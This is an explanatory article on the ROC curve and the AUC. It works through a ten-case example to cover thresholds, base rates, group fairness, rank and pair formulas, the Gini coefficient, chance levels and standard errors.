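# The area under the ROC curve: measuring how well a score separates two classes, and what it can and cannot show about fairness between groups

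## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a score separates two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. Medical researchers use it to judge diagnostic tests, and machine-learning researchers use it to compare models. Some people also compute it separately for groups such as men and women, and read a difference as a sign of unfairness. Whether that reading is sound depends on what the curve plots and what it leaves out.

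ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic. Researchers developed ROC analysis from signal detection theory in the early 1950s to evaluate how well radar operators spotted enemy aircraft and missiles. Lee Lusted brought it into medicine, through radiology, in the 1960s. Krupinski (2017) recounts this history in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*. The method became established in machine learning in the 1990s, when Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compared six learning algorithms on six medical data sets and recommended the AUC over accuracy (the share of cases a model classifies correctly) as a single-number measure.

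### From a score to a decision

Many models output a score for each case rather than a yes or no. The higher the score, the more likely the case is to be positive. "Positive" means only that the case has the outcome being predicted, which may be good or bad: a malignant tumour, a loan default, success in a job. This convention matters when counting errors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, point out that in hiring a missed positive is a qualified person who loses an opportunity. In predicting loan defaults, the positive class is usually default, so the applicant loses out when the model wrongly predicts a positive.

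To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold, the cut-off at or above which a case counts as positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common recommendation is advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or higher.

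The 10% threshold reflects a judgement about harms. Of ten women whose risk is exactly 10%, on average one has a malignant tumour and nine do not, so a surgeon who is only just willing to do advanced surgery at that risk accepts nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that is needed. In general, a threshold of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per correct alarm. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues acceptable thresholds ranging from 5%, or 19 false alarms per correct one, to 40%, or one and a half. A threshold of 50% is right only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case.

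Ten invented cases are enough to show the mechanics:

- Four cases are positive, with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.
- Six cases are negative, with scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and call a case "flagged" if its score reaches the threshold. Each case then has one of four outcomes:

| | Actually positive | Actually negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.6 or higher) | 3 true positives | 1 false positive |
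| Not flagged (score below 0.6) | 1 false negative | 5 true negatives |

Four quantities come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what goes into the denominator.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives flagged at this threshold, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning writers often call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives wrongly flagged, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. Medical papers usually report its complement, the specificity, which here is 5 of 6.

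The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive. Here it is 3 of 4. The TPR happens to have the same value, but its denominator is the number of people who have the disease rather than the number flagged. A patient who has just received a positive result wants to know the PPV.

The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of all cases that are actually positive. Here it is 4 of 10. In the hospital data on which Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%.

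Calibration is a property of the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if the stated risks match the observed ones, so that about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 turn out positive. In symbols, with R for the score and Y = 1 for a positive outcome, P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every score value r. This describes everyone who receives a given score, taken together, and Barocas and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability for one individual. A score that is calibrated for a whole population need not be calibrated within each group. Ten cases are far too few to check calibration. One of the two people who scored 0.4 is positive, which is compatible with almost any true risk.

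### Drawing the curve

A single threshold yields a single pair of rates. The ROC curve comes from trying all the thresholds. Start with one so high that no case reaches it, then lower it past each score in turn:

| Threshold | Positives flagged (of 4) | Negatives flagged (of 6) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
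| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold only adds cases to the flagged set, so neither the TPR nor the FPR falls from one row to the next. The ROC curve plots each row as a point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical, and joins the points in order.

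The curve starts at the bottom left corner, (0,0), and rises straight to (0, 0.50) as the threshold drops past the two highest scores, which both belong to positives. The negative at 0.7 moves it right, the positive at 0.6 moves it up, and the negative at 0.5 moves it right again, to (0.33, 0.75). A positive and a negative are tied at 0.4, so no threshold can flag one without the other, and the curve runs diagonally to (0.50, 1). Every positive has now been flagged, so the three remaining negatives move the curve right along the top edge to (1,1).

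Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, describes a way to draw the curve without thresholds, by sorting the cases from highest score to lowest and then stepping up for each positive and right for each negative. When positives and negatives tie, their steps combine into one diagonal. He also gives the slope of the piece for each score, which is the share of all positives with that score divided by the share of all negatives with it. At 0.4 the slope is 1/4 divided by 1/6, or 1.5, which matches the line's rise of 0.25 over a run of 0.17. A score that only positives have produces a vertical piece, and one that only negatives have produces a flat piece.

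A decision-maker could reach the points along the sloping line by choosing randomly between two thresholds, although no single threshold produces them. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between the thresholds 0.5 and 0.4 gives, on average, the point halfway between the two rows, with a TPR of 0.875 and an FPR of about 0.42.

Software follows the same procedure with small differences. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the function documented in *sklearn.metrics.roc curve* counts a case as positive when its score is at or above the threshold, and sets the first threshold to infinity so that the curve starts at (0,0). By default it also drops points that lie on a straight line between their neighbours, so its output for these ten cases would omit the rows for 0.3 and 0.2. This does not change the curve or its area.

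Every ROC curve runs from (0,0), where nobody is flagged, to (1,1), where everybody is flagged. Neither policy requires any information about the cases. The quality of the score affects only the path between these points. The top left corner, (0,1), represents a threshold that catches every positive and flags no negative. A curve passes through it only if every positive scores above every negative. In the example, the curve misses this corner because the negative at 0.7 scores above two positives and the negative at 0.5 scores above one. The tie at 0.4 lowers the curve slightly more.

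The curve shows the available trade-offs, but choosing among them requires weighing the harms of the two errors. Van Calster and colleagues object to statistical criteria such as picking the threshold whose point lies nearest that corner, here 0.6, because they leave out those harms. If missing a positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery implies, the total harm is 10 units at a threshold of 0.6 (one missed positive and one false alarm) and only 3 at 0.4 (three false alarms).

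### Why the base rate drops out

The TPR uses only the actual positives and the FPR only the actual negatives, so changing the number of each doesn't change either rate, provided the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Suppose each negative in the example had nine copies, making 4 positives and 60 negatives. The base rate would drop from 40% to about 6%. At the threshold of 0.6, the TPR would still be 3 of 4 and the FPR would still be one in six, now 10 of 60. The rest of the curve would not change either.

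The PPV would not stay put. Three true positives would now share the flagged set with ten false ones, and the PPV would fall from 75% to 23%. With b for the base rate, the relation is

PPV = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

Krupinski uses the example of a jungle guide who has to tell poisonous frogs from harmless ones to show how the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common the poisonous frogs are. The guide raises the alarm for 95% of the poisonous frogs and 20% of the harmless ones. If half of 1,000 frogs are poisonous, the guide raises 475 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a PPV of 83%. In a second jungle, where a quarter of 1,000 frogs are poisonous, the same guide raises 238 correct alarms and 150 false ones, a PPV of 61%.

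The condition about the spread of scores often fails in real populations. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, so the TPR and the FPR both rose. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, similarly note that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare.

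A plausible reason is that the patients themselves differ between settings, as well as the proportion who have the disease. At a specialist clinic, patients with the disease tend to have a more advanced form, and those without it often have something else wrong with them, so both groups score higher than their counterparts in the general population. A curve from one hospital may therefore not hold at another, even though the formulas for the TPR and the FPR do not include the base rate.

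### Ranking people and treating groups fairly

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. So a score can rank people well and be badly calibrated, and the reverse can also happen. The curve measures ranking ability, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. Statisticians call this ability "discrimination", which can be confusing when unfair treatment is also under discussion.

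Judging whether a score is used fairly between groups requires information that the ROC curve does not contain, starting with who belongs to which group. Barocas and colleagues sort the many statistical definitions of fairness into three families. The first compares scores, or the share of people flagged, between groups. The second compares the TPR and the FPR between groups. The third compares how often people with the same score turn out positive in each group.

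The pooled ROC curve does not show how false positives are divided between groups. The ten cases could be split into two groups of five, each with two positives and three negatives. At a threshold of 0.5, the two false positives are the negatives scored 0.7 and 0.5. If each group contains one of them, both groups have an FPR of one in three. If the second group contains both, its FPR is two in three and the first group's is zero, but the ROC curve for all ten cases is unchanged.

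## Computing the AUC and reading it as a ranking probability

The area under the ROC curve for the ten invented cases is 0.854. You can calculate it by hand by adding up the areas of strips under the curve, by counting pairs of cases, or by adding up ranks. In terms of pairs, 0.854 means that a random positive has an 85.4% chance of outscoring a random negative, with ties counting half.

### Three computations

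Each of the six negatives moves the curve one sixth of the way along the horizontal axis, so the area under the curve divides into six vertical strips of equal width, one for each negative. The area of a strip is its width times its average height. Five strips are rectangles. The other, for the negative with a score of 0.4, has a sloping top because a positive has the same score. Its height rises from 0.75 to 1, so its average height is 0.875.

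| Negative's score | Average height of its strip | Area of its strip | Positives scoring above it (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.1458 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.1667 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1667 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1667 | 4 |
| Total | | 0.8542 | 20.5 |

Statistical software, such as Stata's *roctab* command, commonly computes the AUC with the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points of the curve with straight lines and adds up the areas of the trapezoids below them. The result is too low if only a few thresholds are plotted, because the straight lines cut across the bulges of the curve. Bradley warned of this for one learning algorithm whose curve, on a set of diabetes data, had only about three useful points. Using every distinct score as a threshold removes this error, though a score with few distinct values still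 gives a curve with few points.

The last column of the table leads to the same number without any geometry. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. In 20 of them the positive has the higher score, in three the negative does (0.7 against 0.6, 0.7 against 0.4, and 0.5 against 0.4), and one pair is tied. So

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (all positive–negative pairs) = 20.5/24 = 0.854.

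Researchers often define the AUC directly as a ranking probability. For example, *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) uses a language model to rank scientific papers and defines the AUC as the probability that a random accepted paper ranks above a random rejected one, with each tie counted as one half.

Ties matter more when the score has few levels. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, analyzed one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems. The reader used a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal), and 51 of the patients were in fact abnormal. Of the 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal patient, 2,487 are in the right order and 310 are tied, which gives an AUC of 0.893 when each tie counts as half. The AUC would be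 0.841 if every tie counted as an error and 0.946 if every tie counted as a success. The trapezoidal rule also gives exactly 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings has an area of 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarseness of the five-point scale.

Comparing every pair becomes slow in large data sets, since 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives make 100 million pairs. Ranks take less work. Sort all the cases together, give the lowest score rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on, and let tied cases share the average of the ranks they occupy. In the example, the two cases at 0.4 occupy ranks 4 and 5, so each gets 4.5. The other positives, at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, have ranks 7, 9 and 10. With S for the sum of the positives' ranks, n1 for the number of positives and n0 for the number of negatives,

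AUC = (S − n1(n1 + 1)/2) / (n1 × n0).

Here S is 30.5 and the subtracted term is 4 × 5/2 = 10, which leaves 20.5 out of 24 again.

We subtract 10 because a positive's rank counts the case itself and every case below it, including other positives. The lowest positive's rank includes one positive (itself), the next includes two, and so on, which adds up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons that involve no negative. Subtracting them leaves only pairs of one positive and one negative. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) proves an equivalent formula by similar counting and notes that, with ties, it holds only for averaged ranks. Giving both cases at 0.4 rank 4 would lower the AUC to 0.833, and giving both rank 5 would raise it to 0.875.

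The subtracted term in the rank formula has to use the number of positives, because S is the sum of the positives' ranks. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) prints it with the number of negatives instead. For the ten cases, the term would then be 21 and the AUC 9.5/24, or 0.396, which would make a good score look worse than guessing. The two versions give the same AUC only when the classes are equal in size, as they are in the paper's own examples, which each have five positives and five negatives.

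Another mistake is to leave out the subtraction. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) describes the rank sum itself as the quantity to divide by the number of pairs. That would give 30.5/24, or 1.27, which is impossible for an area inside a square with sides of length 1. A good test of any code is to check that it returns exactly 1 on a small data set with unequal classes in which every positive scores above every negative.

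### Why the area is a probability

Each strip in the table belongs to one negative, and its height is the share of positives that score above that negative. The general proof uses the same observation, with strips as thin as necessary. In what follows, S₁ is the score of a randomly drawn positive and S₀ is the score of a randomly drawn negative, and we assume for now that the two never tie.

1. The area is the integral of the TPR over the FPR. It adds up thin vertical strips, each with the TPR at some threshold as its height and a small increase in the FPR as its width.
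2. The FPR increases only when the falling threshold passes negatives, and the increase equals the share of all negatives that it passes. Picking a point at random along the FPR axis is therefore the same as drawing a random negative and setting the threshold at its score.
3. At that threshold, the TPR is the share of positives scoring above the negative just drawn. In other words, it is the chance that a random positive outscores this particular negative.
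4. Averaging over all the negatives that might have come up gives the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative.

In symbols, with E for the average over random negatives,

AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR) = E[TPR at threshold S₀] = P(S₁ > S₀).

When positives and negatives can tie, the curve has a sloping piece at each shared score. The average height of that piece is the share of positives above the score plus half the share exactly at it, so

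AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

Counting ties as half is thus a consequence of joining the points with straight lines. It isn't an extra convention.

The proof assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, which Hanley and McNeil considered its most important feature. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) shows that the same steps also work for models that give each person a range of risk instead of a single number. These models have two areas. The smaller is the chance that the positive's whole range lies above the negative's, and the larger is the chance that it does not lie wholly below.

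The result comes from signal detection experiments. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, an observer gets two stimuli, one pure noise and the other noise plus a signal, and has to say which contains the signal. Green and Swets showed that the area under the observer's ROC curve equals the share of correct choices. Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, connected this probability to a well-known statistical test. Hanley and McNeil then explained both results to radiologists. Computing the area from a reader's ratings of individual scans amounts to reconstructing side-by-side comparisons that the reader never made.

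### The Mann–Whitney U and the Gini coefficient

The test that Bamber had in mind is the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to judge whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Its statistic U is the number of pairs in which the member of the chosen group has the higher value, with ties counting half. For the positives in the example, U is 20.5, so

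AUC = U / (n1 × n0).

Anyone who takes U from statistical software should check which number the program prints, because some programs give the rank sum, here 30.5, and others give the smaller of the two classes' U values. Here the smaller value is the negatives' U, 3.5, and dividing it by 24 gives 0.146, which is 1 minus the AUC of 0.854. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the test shows only whether the AUC differs from 0.5, although textbooks usually say it tests whether the two groups have the same distribution. Hanley and McNeil also used the connection between U and the AUC to obtain a standard error for the AUC.

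Some fields report a Gini coefficient in place of the AUC. It is the same information on another scale:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1.

The Gini coefficient for the ten cases is 0.708. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, (20 − 3)/24. It is also twice the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). A Gini coefficient of 0.7 corresponds to an AUC of 0.85, so a reader who mistakes it for an AUC of 0.7 will badly underrate the score.

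"Gini" can also refer to the economists' measure of income inequality, or to an index that Stata computes from a different curve for tests in which risk does not rise steadily with the result. In the Stata manual's invented example, the diseased and healthy groups have similar averages, but the diseased results are five times as spread out, so very high and very low results both point to disease. The AUC is 0.577, which would make the Gini coefficient 0.155, but Stata's index is 0.744. The two indices agree when risk rises steadily with the score.

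### How far apart the two classes lie

An AUC also describes how well separated the positives' scores are from the negatives'. The relation is easiest to see if each class's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), both curves have the same spread, and their means lie d standard deviations apart. Draw one score from each class and subtract the negative's from the positive's. The difference follows a bell curve too. Measured in the original standard deviations, its mean is d, and because the variances of independent draws add up, its own standard deviation is √2. The positive has the higher score whenever the difference is above zero, so

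AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves the formula for curves of unequal spread, which divides the difference between the means by the square root of the sum of the variances. It also uses the formula in reverse to simulate data with a chosen AUC. For the ten-case AUC of 0.854, the reversed formula gives a distance of about 1.5 standard deviations between the means.

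The two curves overlap a good deal even when the AUC is high. The overlap is the area under both curves at once. *GSSMD* (2020), which proposes a measure of the difference between groups in biological experiments, gives it as 2Φ(−d/2). The last column below shows the share of cases that a threshold halfway between the two means would classify correctly.

| Distance between means (d) | AUC | Overlap of the two curves | Correct with the threshold halfway |
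|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 62% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 13% | 93% |

Human height is an example of the third row. By a common estimate, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time. But many women are taller than many men, so guessing a person's sex from height alone would lead to many mistakes.

Real scores often look nothing like bell curves. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so its formula holds for any score that can be turned into two such bell curves by stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order. Hanley and McNeil report that data from medical imaging and from experiments on perception fit this pattern reasonably well. Bradley found that the ROC curves of decision trees, models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, did not. The table is best used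 as a guide to typical AUC values, which should be interpreted through the pair count.

### What the probability does not measure

The share of correct decisions depends on the threshold, whereas the AUC is computed without choosing one, so an AUC of 0.854 does not mean that 85.4% of decisions are correct. In the ten-case example, a threshold of 0.6 classifies eight cases correctly, the most of any threshold, while a threshold of 0.1 flags everybody and classifies only four correctly. For the CT scans, the highest share correct at any threshold listed in Stata's manual is 81.7%, while the AUC is 0.893.

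The two numbers differ because a pair can be in the right order while both members fall on the same side of the threshold. The positive at 0.4 scores above the negative at 0.3, but both are below a threshold of 0.6, so the model misses the positive. Bradley notes that a model classifies both members of a random pair correctly with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). At a threshold of 0.6, this is 0.75 × 0.83, or 62.5%.

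A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee more correct decisions. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that people choosing risk-assessment models commonly assume it does. They compare two models on ten cases, five of them positive. If each model flags its five highest-scoring cases, the one with an AUC of 0.84 gets 60% right and the one with an AUC of 0.64 gets 80% right. This difference is partly due to the threshold, because the first model would also get 80% right if it flagged seven cases. Their other comparison gives each model its best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.88 then gets 80% right, and one with an AUC of 0.84 gets 90% right. The more accurate model ranks one negative above four of the five positives, which puts four pairs in the wrong order but causes only one wrong decision.

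A classifier can also have high accuracy but a low AUC. One of Bradley's data sets covered 113 heart-surgery patients, about a quarter of whom were classed as bleeding excessively afterwards. A decision tree that almost never predicted excessive bleeding had acceptable accuracy, because most patients did not bleed excessively, but its AUC was very low.

Still, the AUC and accuracy tend to move together. Bradley found that the two measures mostly ranked the learning algorithms similarly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite a result by Cortes and Mohri that the average AUC equals the accuracy if the classes are equal in size and every way of making a given number of errors is equally likely. An individual model's AUC can be well above or below that average, and the AUC varies more when the classes are very unequal in size.

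The AUC also differs from the PPV, which is the chance that a flagged person is positive and depends on the threshold and the base rate. The pair in the AUC's definition always contains one positive and one negative, however rare positives are in the population. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, object that the pair reading therefore makes sense only in a forced-choice experiment, where the experimenter guarantees one of each. This seems too strong, since the probability correctly describes how the score orders people even if no one ever faces such a pair. But the objection is a sound warning about individual decisions, because a doctor normally sees one patient, not a pair known to contain exactly one who is ill.

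Multiplying the number of negatives by ten cut the example's PPV from 75% to 23%, but it leaves the AUC at 0.854. The score now orders 205 of 240 pairs correctly, again counting each tie as half. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting rare violence, makes the same point with an AUC of about 0.70, which can occur with a PPV of roughly 70% or roughly 10%, depending on the base rate.

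## What an AUC of 0.5 means, and how far chance can move it

A score unrelated to the outcome has an AUC of 0.5, give or take sampling error. Suppose a computer assigns each patient a random number. The positives' and negatives' numbers come from the same distribution, so a random positive is as likely to score above a random negative as below. With ties counted as half, the AUC is therefore 0.5, whatever the base rate.

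The ROC curve for such a score is the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). The TPR equals the FPR at every threshold, so if 30% of the positives reach a threshold, 30% of the negatives do too. *Robust and flexible inference for the covariate-specific ROC curve* (2020) attributes the diagonal to two completely overlapping distributions. "Overlapping" must mean identical here, since two distributions can cover the same range of scores and still differ in shape. A score that is the same for everybody also has an AUC of 0.5, because every pair is tied.

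Unlike the AUC, accuracy has no fixed chance level. If 5% of cases are positive, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate and a coin toss is 50% accurate, though neither can tell the classes apart. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) lists the constant chance level among the advantages of the AUC.

### Values below 0.5

Reversing the order of the scores, for example by negating them, swaps the correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs and leaves ties unchanged, so an AUC of A becomes 1 − A. An AUC of 0 means that every positive scores below every negative, so the score separates the classes perfectly but in the wrong direction.

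An AUC well below 0.5 is often a coding error. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Low values suggest heart failure, so the analyst has to tell the software that smaller results count as more positive. In one published comparison of methods for reading electrocardiograms, five of the eleven AUCs were below 0.5, which He and colleagues attribute to getting this setting wrong. Swapping the two class labels or using the predicted probability of the negative class has the same effect.

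A useless score will have an AUC below 0.5 in about half of all samples, so He and colleagues go too far in treating every such AUC as an error to correct. If researchers reversed the score whenever this happened, useless scores would appear to have some value. With 20 positives and 80 negatives, their average AUC would be about 0.56. Researchers should choose the score's direction using prior knowledge or separate data.

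The testing procedure can also push the AUC down. With small data sets, researchers often use leave-one-out cross-validation. They set one case aside, train the model on the rest, score the one left out, and repeat this for every case. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that this procedure can give a model that has learned nothing an AUC below 0.5.

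Suppose we score each of the ten cases, four of them positive, using a model that predicts the base rate in its training data, which is the other nine cases. If the case is positive, three of the other nine are positive, so it scores 0.33. If it is negative, four of the other nine are positive, so it scores 0.44. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the AUC is 0.

Real models show a weaker form of this effect, because their predictions stay close to the training average when the data contain little signal. On random data, Austin and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.23 from logistic regression and 0.48 from two other methods. Reversing the logistic regression's scores would give an AUC of 0.77 on the same random data. They correct the problem by dropping a random case of the opposite class from the training data each time a case is held out, which keeps the class balance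 constant. With this change, the results for random data centred on 0.5 again.

### A score can be informative and still have an AUC of 0.5

A score unrelated to the class has an AUC of 0.5, but a related score can have one too. Suppose all the negatives score between 0.4 and 0.6, half the positives score below 0.2, and the other half score above 0.8. Each negative scores above half the positives and below the other half, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Yet every negative is within 0.1 of 0.5, and every positive is more than 0.3 away, so a cutoff on the distance from 0.5 classifies everyone correctly. Using that distance as the score gives an AUC of 1.

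Some medical measurements behave a little like this, since very low and very high blood sugar are both dangerous. The Stata manual's example of widely spread results among the diseased is a milder case. So an AUC of 0.5 means that positives do not tend to score higher than negatives, but the score may still carry other information about who is positive. *%diag_test*, which presents a program for evaluating diagnostic tests, leaves out this possibility when it describes a test with an AUC of 0.5 as predicting either a random class or the same class for everyone.

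The ROC curve distinguishes the score in the example from a useless one, whose curve would stay near the diagonal. As the threshold drops, the example's curve rises from (0,0) to (0, 0.5) past the high-scoring positives, runs flat to (1, 0.5) past all the negatives, and then rises to (1,1) past the remaining positives. It is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and the two areas between the curve and the diagonal are equal, so the AUC is 0.5.

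In a small sample, the curve of a useless score can also cross the diagonal by chance, so a crossing does not prove a two-sided pattern. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings, calls curves that cross the diagonal "improper". It cites an observation by Pan and Metz that such crossings do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data. That makes sense for a radiologist's rating, which already expresses suspicion of disease. With a raw laboratory value, however, both high and low results can indicate disease, so it is worth plotting the scores of both classes before discarding it.

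A marker can also be useful for only some patients. *Capturing biomarkers associated with Alzheimer disease subtypes using data distribution characteristics* warns that screening by AUC may discard markers that identify a single subtype of a disease. Suppose a marker is higher in one fifth of patients than in any healthy person, and its values in the other patients are distributed as they are in healthy people. Its AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Many researchers would dismiss that marker, although a high threshold would identify a fifth of the patients with no false positives.

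### How far chance moves a useless score

An AUC computed from a sample will differ from the AUC in the whole population. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a useless score without ties, every order of the cases is equally likely, and the standard error follows from counting the orders:

SE = √[(n1 + n0 + 1) / (12 × n1 × n0)],

where n1 and n0 are again the numbers of positives and negatives. With 20 positives and 80 negatives, this is √(101/19,200), or 0.073. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so AUCs from about 0.36 to 0.64 are unremarkable for a score that is no better than random numbers.

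For a sample as small as the ten invented cases, we can count every possible ranking. The four positives can occupy the ten ranks in 210 ways, and 12 of these give an AUC of at least 0.833. A useless score would therefore reach 0.833 about 6% of the time. If the cases were real, their AUC of 0.854 would be weak evidence that the score works.

### The standard error of a useful score

The formula above applies only when the true AUC is 0.5. For other values, Hanley and McNeil give

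SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 × n0)},

where A is the AUC. Q1 is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q2 is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives.

Q1 and Q2 are needed because the pairs are not independent. If they were, A(1 − A) would be enough, as it is for coin tosses. But a single negative with an unusually high score can put its pairs with many positives in the wrong order. Two independent pairs would both be in the right order with probability A². Q1 − A² and Q2 − A² measure how much more often this happens when the pairs share a negative or a positive, respectively.

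Q1 and Q2 can be counted from the data or approximated from the AUC alone:

Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A).

The approximations are exact if the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil tried other shapes, including bell curves, and found that the standard error hardly changed. For their CT scans, the standard error found by counting is 0.032, so the 95% interval around the AUC of 0.893 runs from about 0.83 to 0.96.

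For a useless score, Q1 and Q2 are both 1/3, because each of three random cases is equally likely to have the highest score, and the same is true of the lowest. Substituting these values and A = 0.5 into the general formula gives the simpler one, which is a good way to check code. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print the number of positives where the last term should have the number of negatives, an error this check would catch. With 20 positives, 80 negatives and an AUC of 0.75, the correct standard error is 0.067, but their version gives 0.039.

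### The rarer class limits the precision

The table shows what happens to the standard error as the two classes grow.

| Positives | Negatives | SE if the true AUC is 0.5 | SE if the true AUC is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| 80 | 320 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

When positives are few, collecting a hundred times as many negatives barely reduces the standard error. With 20 positives, the standard error at an AUC of 0.75 cannot fall below 0.063, however many negatives there are, because the uncertainty about where positives score remains. A sample of 50 positives and 50 negatives gives a smaller standard error than one with 20 positives and 8,000 negatives. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases in both classes. A study that reports only an AUC and "8,020 patients" omits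 the number of positives, which matters most for judging how precise the AUC is.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticize the AUC for this sensitivity to imbalance, since risk assessments often predict rare events. Baker and colleagues agree that imbalance widens the interval, but reply that a formula shows by how much, and that accuracy has no such formula. They are right about the AUC but wrong about accuracy, which at a fixed threshold is a simple proportion with a standard formula for its standard error. Still, the shortage of positives is a problem with the data, and any measure of how well a model detects positives, including the TPR, will be imprecise when there are only 20 of them.

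### What DeLong and the bootstrap add

The method of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, from 1988, estimates the standard error directly from the scores. For each positive, compute the share of negatives that it outscores, and for each negative, the share of positives that outscore it, with ties counting half. In the ten-case example, the positives' shares are 1, 1, 0.833 and 0.583. The negatives' shares are the strip heights from the calculation of the area: 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1, 1 and 1. Then

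SE = √(V1/n1 + V0/n0),

where V1 is the sample variance of the positives' shares (dividing by n1 − 1) and V0 is that of the negatives' shares. Here the standard error is 0.128, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.10. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the symmetric interval is clearly wrong. Hanley and McNeil had warned about this: as the true AUC approaches 1, sample values spread further down than up, and the interval should be lopsided too.

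Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, simulated 100 combinations of sample size, separation and spread, with 5,000 samples for each. For continuous scores with at least 25 cases per class, DeLong's method, Hanley and McNeil's method and Bamber's older method gave similar results. When the score had only a few levels, Hanley and McNeil's standard errors tended to be too large. In small samples with well-separated classes, all three methods tended to give standard errors that were too small, so the lower limit of 0.60 for the ten cases is not very reliable.

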